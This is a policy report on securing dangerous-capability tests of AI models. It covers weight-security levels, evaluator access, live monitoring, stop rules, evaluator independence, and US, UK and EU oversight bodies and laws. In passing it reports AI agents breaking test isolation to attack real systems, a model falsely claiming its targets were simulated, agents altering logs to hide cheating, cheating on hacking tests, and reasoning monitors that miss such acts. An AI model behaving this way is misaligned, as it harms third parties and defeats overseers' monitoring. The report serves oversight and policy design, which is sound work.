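*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research institute RAND, defines five levels of security for model weights. Each level is based on the strongest attacker that the defences could probably stop.

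| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency, routine operation | 100 experts, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Leading state agency, top-priority operation | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

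If a developer guards its main servers at SL3 but lends the weights to a laboratory at SL2, the weights have only SL2 protection, because a thief will look for the least protected copy. Stronger protection slows research because fewer people can work with the weights. RAND thought companies would need help from national security agencies to reach SL5.

These resource estimates date from before AI agents could find new software flaws on their own, so a small group may now be able to do what once took a larger one. The levels also measure only resistance to theft, so a site at SL4 could still let a model email people outside it.

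For a single test, developers can protect the model weights by making as few copies as possible, encrypting them and limiting who can load them. Anthropic has cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights. The automated accounts matter because an agent that takes one over gets the same access as the account's owner.

### What outside evaluators can do

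Outside evaluators can reach a model through an interface, on the developer's premises or by holding the weights themselves.

An interface lets evaluators send prompts to a model on the developer's servers. With the safeguards off, this is enough for question benchmarks, uplift trials and many agent tasks. It creates no new copy of the weights, and a small team can use it without buying expensive hardware. But evaluators can't examine the model's internal activity or retrain the model, and they have to trust that the developer has connected them to the right version.

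On site, evaluators can also examine records and question staff. Anthropic agreed to give METR eight weeks of wide access to investigate Anthropic's incidents, with an option to extend. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. This kind of access can reveal missed warnings and careless decisions that evaluators would not find by prompting the model alone. But the developer sets the terms, and it may restrict what the evaluators publish.

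Evaluators who hold the model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing, suppress its recognition of tests and keep their questions secret from the developer. But they have to protect the weights as securely as the developer does and pay for computers that can run the model. For most biology tests, access through an interface with the safeguards off is probably enough. The case for handing over weights is strongest where the questions are secret or where evaluators need to study the model's internal activity. A cheaper compromise is for the developer to run the evaluators' analysis code on its own machines and return the results, though the developer would then see the code.

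As long as testing is voluntary, all of these arrangements depend on permission. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, AISI published a letter in September saying that no organization outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1.

### Staff and live monitoring

Anyone in the test room can memorize an answer, and network controls can't prevent that. Background checks reduce the risk, and the law requires security clearances for some nuclear tests. But vetting is slow and shrinks an already small pool of specialists. Dividing up access can protect more than additional checks, because the biologists who grade answers don't need access to the model's weights and the engineers who load the weights don't need to see the answers.

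Several of the failures in July lasted for days or longer because nobody was watching the tests as they ran. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, responded that systems like these need real-time oversight and that detecting failures afterwards will not be enough. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the tests. A random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six bad runs among the 141,006.

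Anthropic now uses a live monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. In Anthropic's own tests, monitors of this kind reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. Another monitor, which checks a model's written reasoning after the run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the model's claim that everything was simulated as true. A site should therefore have at least one alarm triggered only by the model's actions, such as contacting an outside address.

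Monitoring may also become less effective. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Its companion, *Technical primer* (2026), adds that many of the techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. These are good reasons not to let monitoring replace isolation.

The monitor and its logs also need protection. Logs should go to a system that the model can't reach, because some of OpenAI's agents tried to erase or alter their message logs to hide cheating. The attempts OpenAI found did not affect the logs its monitors used. In a biology test, the monitor also has to run inside the secure site, because sending transcripts to an outside service would spread the hazardous answers.

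### When to stop

A stop procedure sets out what ends a test, who can end it and what happens if nobody responds. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. Under that rule, the default after the June 27 alert would have been to pause. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

Thirty minutes might have been enough in July, when the agents took almost 13 hours to get from their first code on a Hugging Face server to administrator access across several of its systems. But some harmful actions take seconds. Stopping the test automatically is faster, but false alarms can ruin expensive runs, and staff who see too many may start to ignore alerts or loosen the settings. It makes sense to stop automatically when the model crosses a clear boundary, such as connecting to an outside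 computer, and to have a person judge ambiguous behaviour. That person should not need a manager's permission to stop the test.

### Keeping, destroying and reporting

Destroying a test's outputs leaves less to steal, but it also destroys evidence. Anthropic found its January incident in August because it still had the transcripts. A reasonable compromise is to wipe working copies quickly and keep one encrypted record for a fixed period, with someone outside the test team holding the key. The testers can also give an outside body a digital fingerprint of the record, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. An auditor could then confirm that the record is the original, but could not rule out that someone had copied it.

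After an incident, the people affected need to hear first because they may have to change passwords or repair systems. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on July 24, told Irregular and tried to contact the three organizations on July 27, and published its account on July 30. Publishing quickly can lead to errors, and that account was too confident about what the models had believed. A quick factual notice, followed later by an analysis of causes, would help victims without requiring the developer to guess.

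Public reports help other testers too, as Anthropic's search after OpenAI's disclosure shows. But they can also give attackers ideas, so the full technical account may have to go only to a regulator or the affected company. OpenAI's early warnings suggest that developers should report near misses as well. In late May its agents had not yet broken into Hugging Face's systems, but their messages to each other and their internet access already showed that the isolation had failed.

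### Safety against realism

AISI had a good reason for leaving internet access on. A real attacker can search for information, download tools and take advantage of other people's mistakes, so a model that can't do the same may score below its true ability. A model may also recognize an isolated test more easily, so isolation can make it look both less capable and better behaved than it is.

Realistic test environments can be dangerous, though. Cyber exercises often include lifelike companies and websites, so a model has some reason to treat a real company as part of the exercise. Anthropic's research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it could access was real and wrongly decided that it was a replica of the entire internet. Models may make this mistake more easily as simulations improve.

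Testers who want to understand an incident safely have to replay it in a simulation, which makes the results hard to interpret. According to Anthropic's figures in Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the AISI transcript, while three other models did so in 0 to 13%. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the evaluation, so the figures don't prove that the problem is limited to one model.

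A model's claim that it thought a target was simulated is not enough to excuse an attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model mentions a simulation. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* adds that the attack rate did not fall when AISI's researchers told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test.

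A test can be isolated without being obvious to the model. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built simulated tests that models could not reliably distinguish from real use. Testers can also give a model saved copies of websites, or use another model to simulate outside services. These methods take work and can't reproduce everything on the internet, but they provide many of the cues of real use without exposing any real targets.

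Most CBRN tests can be run in isolation with fairly little loss. A model doesn't need internet access to explain why a cell culture died, and volunteers in an uplift trial can search the web on separate computers. Isolation limits tests for hacking and loss of control more, because contact with outside systems is part of what testers want to measure. Testers could still do most of this work in isolation and require a written justification for any run with limited internet access.

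### A checklist for one biology test

Suppose Northgate wants to know whether its next model can help people troubleshoot growing a harmless virus, as a stand-in for a dangerous one. Northgate removes the model's safeguards and recruits 12 biology students for three days. Two virologists write the problems and grade the answers. The last column of the checklist marks what could be verified under a law.

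| Item | What Northgate does | Could a law verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Writes down the permitted tasks and tools before the test | Yes, from a dated document |
| Solvable tasks | Has a virologist solve every problem by the intended route | Yes, from signed results |
| Site | Runs the model on dedicated machines with no link to its research network | Yes, by inspection |
| Network | Lets students' terminals reach only the model, and tries to connect out each morning | Mostly: an inspector can repeat the check but can't rule out an unknown flaw |
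| Weights | Keeps one encrypted copy that two people must unlock together | Mostly: access records show who loaded it, but not whether a skilled thief could get in |
| People | Vets everyone, keeps phones outside and gives each student only their own problems | Partly: records prove the checks, but not that people will keep secrets |
| Monitoring | Blocks outside connections automatically and has a person watch each session | Partly: logs show that the monitor ran, and planted cases show some of what it catches |
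| Stop | Ends the session at any outside connection, and pauses it if the person on duty can't explain another alert within ten minutes | Partly: a drill can test this, but staff may act differently in a real emergency |
| Outputs | Grades answers inside and releases only scores that a second person has checked | Partly: release records help, but can't show what people remember |
| Retention | Wipes working copies within a week and keeps one encrypted record for two years | Partly: a fingerprint proves that the record is unaltered, but not that no other copy exists |
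| Reporting | Warns anyone affected within 24 hours and reports near misses to a regulator | Partly: dates prove prompt reporting of known incidents, but not that Northgate found them all |

AISI would prefer to develop such practices with industry. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the practices could later inform formal technical standards, but that the institute isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers. A legislature that did want to impose requirements could most easily require documents, inspections and records. An inspector could also arrange a surprise drill, in which a harmless program tries to contact an outside computer during the test, and measure how long Northgate takes to notice and stop the session.

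## Choosing who writes the tests and who runs them

Northgate could pass every check on that list and still decide by itself how dangerous its model is. A testing requirement creates four jobs: setting the threshold, designing the test, running it and judging the result. Anthropic kept control of all four when it decided that Mythos 5.2 fell short of the CB-2 threshold, which it had reworded that same year. A law could leave these jobs with the developer or give some of them to a private evaluator or a government body.

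### Who suits which job

| Job | Developer | Private evaluator | Government body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the threshold | Knows what it can measure, but profits from a lenient threshold | Has expertise, but nobody elected or appointed it | Answers to voters and courts, but moves slowly |
| Design the test | Knows the model best, but could train it on the questions | Can write new questions quickly and keep them private | Has secret knowledge, but few specialists |
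| Run the test | Has the model and the machines, but little reason to push for a bad result | Has a reputation to protect, but needs permission to get in | Can use classified sites, but buys equipment slowly |
| Judge the result | Understands the evidence, but pays for any delay | Can be frank if it doesn't need the next contract | Can give public reasons, but may face political pressure |

A government has the best claim to set the threshold. Deciding how much extra risk of a mass poisoning is acceptable is a value judgment, and the people who would bear the risk can vote out a government but not a company's board. A government's slowness also does less harm in setting the threshold than in writing the tests, because a threshold can last for years while the tests change with each model.

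Designing a test takes specialists who know where a real attacker would get stuck. Private evaluators can hire them more easily than most agencies can, except for tests on nuclear weapons, where the government has to write the questions. Whoever designs the test should withhold part of it from the developer, because the questions could otherwise end up in the model's training data, even by accident.

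Developers are well placed to run routine tests, since they can repeat them on every version of a model. To check that the developer made a real effort, outsiders can repeat a few tests they choose themselves. Suppose a developer runs 40 tests and makes a poor effort on 10 of them. An evaluator who repeats five at random has about a 78% chance of picking at least one of the 10.

Judging the results requires independence above all, which officials don't automatically have. They may be too cautious because the public would blame them for a disaster but not for delaying a useful product, or too lenient because the president wants the product released. Requiring officials to explain their decisions in writing and giving a right of appeal would help with both problems.

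### What each body can do in late 2026

| Body | Main resources | How it gets models | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million a year, plus a temporary loan | Voluntary agreements with five developers | Nothing |
| NSA | Classified tests of hacking skill | Voluntary early access | Nothing |
| Energy Department | Weapons scientists and classified computers | Voluntary arrangements | Nothing |
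| UK AISI | £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff | Voluntary agreements | Nothing |
| EU AI Office | 36 staff in its evaluation unit and 60 outside experts | Can request access by law | Documents and evaluations, backed by fines |
| Private evaluators | Varies | The developer's permission | Nothing |

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is probably the best-equipped public tester for most of these risks. It says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, and by December 2025 it had tested over 30 models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's testers, who come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, found major safety gaps in every leading model they tried. But the institute isn't a regulator, and developers can refuse it access.

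UK AISI also has close ties to government and industry. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI and used to lead OpenAI's governance team. These ties probably make the institute more influential and better informed, but they also mean its independence depends partly on its staff.

The EU AI Office has the legal powers that UK AISI lacks, but Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted only 36 people in the unit that would use those powers. According to Verdict, a new scientific panel of independent experts supports the office, with the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as lead scientific adviser. The panel adds expertise but can't replace staff who run tests every day.

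CAISI has far less money than its British counterpart, UK AISI. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. It put UK AISI's funding at almost six times that amount. UK AISI also had more than three times the staff. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of UK AISI's, apparently because it leaves out the loan.

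*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a proposal from the policy research group Federation of American Scientists, estimates that a stronger CAISI would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, with 80 to 150 technical staff. The testing would need only 128 to 512 advanced AI chips, a tiny fraction of what developers use for training. Much of the difficulty is in protecting those chips from foreign governments, because some tests require the model's weights.

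A House bill that would make CAISI permanent provides $20 million a year, less than a third of the lowest running cost in that estimate. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will eventually need about $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also supports more resources. He told Congress that testing experts can easily earn more in the private sector, and suggested recruiting them for temporary "tours of duty". These recruits would bring recent experience, but some would be testing the models of companies they hoped to work for next.

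### How the White House sidelined CAISI

CAISI's trouble in 2026 was partly political. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, officials had realized that Burns used to work for Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Excluding everyone who has worked for a leading developer would remove an obvious conflict of interest, but it would also rule out many of the people who know how to test these models.

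In May the Commerce Department deleted its announcement of the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, as Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reported within a week of the signing. In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration carried out the new executive order. Some officials took this as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. OpenAI was among the companies that wanted to preserve CAISI's role.

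Transformer concluded in July that CAISI was sidelined, but not in danger of closing. CAISI was still testing models, and its staff included the widely respected Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. But its findings had little effect. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. The outcome depended mostly on a contest among presidential advisers and business leaders, and no law required them to listen to CAISI.

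Transformer also reported that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This doesn't prove that CAISI found none, since it may have reported problems privately or found some that were too sensitive to publish. But unless CAISI publishes findings, it can't easily rebut the charge that it has none.

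The halt to publication was partial. In late July, CAISI and UK AISI released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), which found that the Chinese model trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. One report doesn't establish a pattern, but a government that published only its tests of foreign models would give its own public a misleading picture.

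Little had improved by November. The administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The head of NIST was running it as acting director, and it had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press. Two former officials told the AP anonymously that the White House had recently asked the center's leaders to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that political staff could soften the findings to please the industry. Others think the center could gain influence and money by being closer to the president, and both could happen at once.

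Some of the most useful public evidence about American models comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. In September, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorized attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

### Which US agency should lead

The case for the Commerce Department is that CAISI already has measurement specialists and working relationships with developers. The department has made CAISI the industry's main point of contact for testing, according to NIST. But Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which could conflict with delaying a valuable product. For this reason, some members of the House Science Committee have considered moving CAISI to the Energy, War or State Department, two people familiar with the talks told Transformer.

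The Energy Department knows far more about nuclear weapons than CAISI and already has secure sites. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill and a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn would both set up a testing programme there. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, objects in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) that Blackburn's programme would duplicate CAISI. Her draft would give the department 90 days to build the programme and no new money.

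Under the current draft, the objection about money is decisive, because a department that had to start testing within 90 days on its existing budget would have to take people from other work or do the tests badly. The objection about duplication is stronger for some subjects than others. Two general programmes would compete for the same few specialists in AI and biology. But CAISI can't replace Energy's weapons scientists in tests for nuclear risks, so giving those tests to Energy would duplicate very little.

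The Foundation for American Innovation also worries about theft, because the draft would require developers to hand over model weights on request. It lists 159 successful intrusions into the Energy Department's computers between 2010 and 2014, a Russian breach of the department's business networks in 2020, and a 2025 breach of a Kansas City plant that makes parts for nuclear weapons. These breaches are a good argument against sending weights to an ordinary office network, but a weaker one against using an isolated site. The think tank acknowledges that developers' own security sometimes fails too. Moving the work to Commerce wouldn't solve the problem, because CAISI would also need a secure facility before it could hold weights.

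The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, has the strongest claim to classified tests of hacking skill. The June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the NSA's director the final decision on which models are skilled enough at hacking to fall under the voluntary scheme. It also gives the agency a leading role in developing the classified benchmark used in that decision.

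The NSA would therefore help set the threshold and then judge whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert could catch the NSA's mistakes. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, adds that developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify. Foreign developers would also have to submit their models to an American spy agency, and some would surely refuse.

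Some of this secrecy has a good reason. As Hickok (2026) acknowledges in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, a public benchmark could reveal to attackers which techniques the government can detect. But the order doesn't require even an unclassified summary for Congress, and it gives Congress's auditors no role. In November the administration also refused to release key documents about the scheme to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

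The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors. These centers are private organizations that work under long-term government contracts. They have cleared staff and secure buildings, and developers don't pay them. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The centers would find it easier to resist pressure from developers than from the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, pays for much of their work.

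These agencies' strengths differ enough that one could lead without running every test. Commerce could coordinate the work and publish the methods, Energy could handle nuclear tests, and the NSA could handle the classified part of hacking tests. CAISI already convenes a small version of this, the TRAINS Taskforce, which brings together national security experts from several agencies. According to NIST, the taskforce lets evaluators from across the government take part in CAISI's tests and give feedback. But feedback doesn't settle disputes between agencies, so a law would have to specify whose judgement prevails.

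### Evaluators that developers pay

Private evaluators can grow faster than a government office because they can pay market salaries. They are also central to the accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, the accord combines internal evaluations with external audits and board reviews. This arrangement is weak because the company being examined chooses the examiner. The Associated Press points out that developers can limit evaluators' access or stop using them.

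A fixed fee doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Suppose an evaluator charges Northgate $1 million for a test, whatever the result, and hopes for four more contracts at the same price. The chance of losing them all is 10% after a favourable report and 50% after an unfavourable one. Compared with a favourable report, an unfavourable one costs the evaluator an expected $1.6 million in future work, which is more than the fee for the test.

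Needing access to a developer's models can influence an evaluator in the same way as payment. An evaluator that accepts no money still needs the developer's permission to test the next model, and may hesitate to publish findings that would end the relationship. METR severely criticized Anthropic's risk report even though Anthropic could have vetoed the review, so dependence doesn't always silence an evaluator. But there is no way to count the criticisms that evaluators withhold.

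Financial auditing has long had this problem, because public companies pay the accountants who check their books. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was also earning large consulting fees from it. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, made independent board members responsible for hiring the auditor, and created a body to inspect audit firms. Similar rules could stop an AI evaluator from selling safety advice to a developer and then grading the result.

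The comparison has some support in the administration. Jay Clayton, who leads the White House task force on AI, has pointed to the risk-management models of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he used to chair, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

Financial auditors apply detailed accounting rules, but AI evaluators have nothing comparable. Under the timetable in a Reuters report carried by The Standard, the six companies should hire their external auditors by the end of December, but the minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until the end of January. The auditors could start work before those standards exist. An evaluator of frontier models may also have only a handful of possible clients, whereas an accounting firm with hundreds of clients can survive losing one.

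Licensing would give evaluators a reason to be strict, because a lenient one could lose its licence. Under a draft bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, a relocated CAISI would license and oversee independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that audit frontier developers. According to Transformer, a developer would have to use a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. Licensing would work only if CAISI had enough skilled staff to recognize a lenient audit, which again raises the problem of its budget.

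A ban on fees that depend on the result is easy to write and worth having, but it would not change the incentives in Northgate's case, where the fee was already fixed. A stronger remedy would be for the regulator to assign evaluators and pay them from a levy on all developers. Northgate could then neither choose a friendly evaluator nor punish a strict one. But the regulator might assign an evaluator who knew little about the model, or favour evaluators who shared its views.

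A yearly review of the market could show whether the other rules were working. Reviewers could check how much of each evaluator's income came from its largest client, and how often developers changed evaluators after a bad report. They could also have a second team repeat a sample of the tests. If evaluators that depended heavily on one developer kept producing more favourable results than the second team, the regulator would have a reason to step in.

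### Common methods, and what they leave out

Test results from different bodies are hard to compare unless they use similar methods. Governments have worked on this since November 2024 through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which now includes Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the AI Security Institute. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the United Kingdom its coordinator, the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

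The network started with automated evaluations, which a computer can run and score. Early in 2026 it published a list of agreed practices and open questions. Its first full guidance, International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), followed in July. The guidance, which developers don't have to follow, covers matters such as how to define a test's purpose and choose a suitable test. The members intend such guidance partly for private evaluators, according to the AI Security Institute (2026), and in Seoul that month they talked with companies and civil society groups about the difficulties of testing AI agents.

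The choice of countries involves a compromise between speed and legitimacy. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares several possible groups. The countries that signed a declaration on AI safety in Seoul in 2024 could act quickly and had plenty of expertise, but standards from such a small group would have little legitimacy elsewhere. According to the paper, this group was best suited to standards that reflect shared values, such as safety thresholds. A worldwide standards body would include more countries, such as Brazil, Egypt and India. The present network is closer to the small group and does not include China, whose developers make some of the strongest open models.

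Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed turning the network into an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would monitor whether countries complied with common safeguards, and countries that did not could lose access to advanced chips. The network has instead concentrated on the science of measurement, which is less ambitious, but inspectors would need agreed measurements before they could enforce safeguards.

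The companies that signed the September accord agreed to meet regularly to set common standards, according to CBS News. They know a great deal about which tests work, but standards they write by themselves may leave out anything that would delay their own products.

Tests of AI agents are among the least standardized. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies them, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even for simple tasks such as booking a flight. Older methods check only whether the agent booked the right flight, and can miss a serious mistake along the way. UK AISI has found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability, so evaluators also need a common rule on whether to count successes achieved by cheating.

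Evaluators also have to decide how much computing an agent may use. According to the AI Security Institute, raising the usual limits changes both a model's measured ability and how fast AI seems to be progressing. Suppose a law sets a threshold of 50% success on a set of tasks. One evaluator allows a million tokens per task and measures 40%, while another allows 10 million and measures 60%. Both ran the test correctly, but only the second would find that the model had crossed the threshold.

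CBRN trials have the same problem with their baselines and volunteers. Amazon and Anthropic define the person a model might help differently, and there is no common rule for which comparison group a developer should use. Until governments agree on such rules, a law could require evaluators to report the computing limit, the tools, the comparison group and how they counted cheating. A second evaluator could then repeat the test under the same conditions and find out whether a difference in results came from the model or the method.

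## What laws and governments already require

European law contains several rules of this kind. American states mainly require developers to keep their own written promises, and the federal government relies on voluntary agreements. But in June 2026, the federal government used export law to stop two models that Anthropic had already released.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. Article 55 requires these companies to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to keep the models secure. Most of the detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*,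 whose safety and security chapter is 40 pages long.

A developer can sign the Code and use it to show that it complies with the Act, or show this in another way. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

Signatories must assess every model for four risks and any others they identify. One is that the model enables CBRN attacks or accidents, including by making them much easier for newcomers or much more damaging. The others are loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Unlike the American definitions of catastrophic risk, this definition doesn't depend on deaths or damage.

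The Code requires testers to elicit at least as much capability from the model as the attackers in their scenario could, and to give it the tools it is likely to have in real use. They must also minimise the chance that it deliberately underperforms. In one of Anthropic's biology tests, Mythos 5.1 had about $50 worth of tokens, a budget that would be hard to defend under this standard if the scenario's attacker were a well-funded laboratory.

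Signatories must also make their results valid and repeatable, and the Code lists adequate sample sizes and statistical power as ways to show this. An uplift trial with 8 to 10 people in each group would therefore need a good justification. For most risks, the Code describes at least 20 business days as a suitable period for designing, running and analysing the tests.

After testing, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable, using its own criteria. For each of the four risks, it must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also justify the tiers and leave a safety margin for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model and safeguards that people get around. A threshold like Anthropic's CB-2, which depends on whether a model could replace rare experts, is hard to call measurable. Because the Code doesn't set the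 tiers, two developers could get the same result in a biology test, reach opposite decisions and both comply.

Qualified outside evaluators must test the model too, with two exceptions. The first applies if the new model is about as safe as, or safer than, a suitable reference model, such as one that has already been through the whole process. This exception is of little use at the frontier, because the new model must not score materially higher than the reference model on the relevant benchmarks. The second applies if the developer searches early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't appoint anyone qualified. The developer must then treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty. Developers may use this exception fairly often, because so few people can test for these risks.

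The evaluators must not depend financially on the developer. The Code doesn't specify whether a fee for the evaluation counts as dependence. An evaluator that got most of its income from one developer would presumably be ineligible, which would further reduce the number of available evaluators.

The Code is less demanding about secure conditions. Developers must protect unreleased weights against attackers comparable to ten professionals with several months and €1 million, which is close to the SL3 attacker on RAND's scale. They must also use sandboxes to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out. But the Code doesn't specifically require testers to disconnect a dangerous test from the internet or monitor it live. A setup like UK AISI's in July, with virtual machines and an open internet connection, might satisfy the Code.

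### How far release depends on the tests

Under the Code, a signatory must complete the full assessment before putting a model on the EU market, and may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must withhold the model, restrict it or add safeguards, and then assess it again. The developer itself decides whether the risks are acceptable, and no official has to approve that decision.

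Officials get little time to object before release. The developer must finalise its framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and give the AI Office a copy within five business days. It must also send a separate report on the model by the day of release, with the test results, the reasons for going ahead and at least five random samples from each relevant test. If the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days after release. The public could therefore use a model for three weeks before officials see its test results.

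The developer may redact the report only where national security law requires it. This exception would probably cover the results of an NNSA test, so European officials could learn less about a model's nuclear knowledge than about its other dangers. The public sees only a summary, and only to the extent needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

The Code would have required more of Northgate. The company would have had to test its filter against determined users, let outside evaluators try the model, and explain in writing why an uplift of 40 percentage points was acceptable. Its managers could still have released the model on schedule, but officials could have challenged their written justification, and a poor one could have cost the company a lot of money.

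### The Commission's powers since August

The European Commission has had the power to challenge such decisions since August 2, 2026. According to a law-firm note on Mondaq, the Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model if those are insufficient, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU (Articles 91 to 93 of the Act). Article 101 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

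The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 29. It asked some model developers about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named these developers, but Mondaq notes that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The AI Office sent other requests, about training data and copyright, to more than 30 companies.

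A request for information only starts an investigation and doesn't delay a release. Since the full test results may arrive on release day or later, the EU's power to stop a model works mainly as a power to recall it. A recall may be enough for a model that runs on the developer's servers, because the developer can switch it off, but it comes too late if people have already downloaded the weights.

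### State laws that enforce a developer's own promises

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and puts its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and what thresholds they use. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarizes their risk assessments and describes how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

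SB 53 sets no test that a model must pass. Its strongest provision lets the state attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that revenue.

Northgate would probably have complied with this law. It added a filter, which met its promise of safeguards above its threshold, and its managers considered a delay, which was all it had said it "may consider". If it had also published the framework and described the trial honestly, California would have had little reason to fine it. A company that promises less has less to violate, so cautious lawyers have a reason to keep the framework vague. Publication creates some pressure to make firmer commitments, since customers and journalists can compare companies' promises.

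There is a reasonable case for this approach. The science of testing changes every few months, so if a state wrote a particular benchmark into law, every model could soon get the top score on it. California also doesn't need to employ virologists to check whether a company did what it promised. But the approach works only as well as the promises, and Stelling and colleagues found that these are often vague.

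New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state has opened registration for large developers. It too applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to publish frameworks. Developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's, and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

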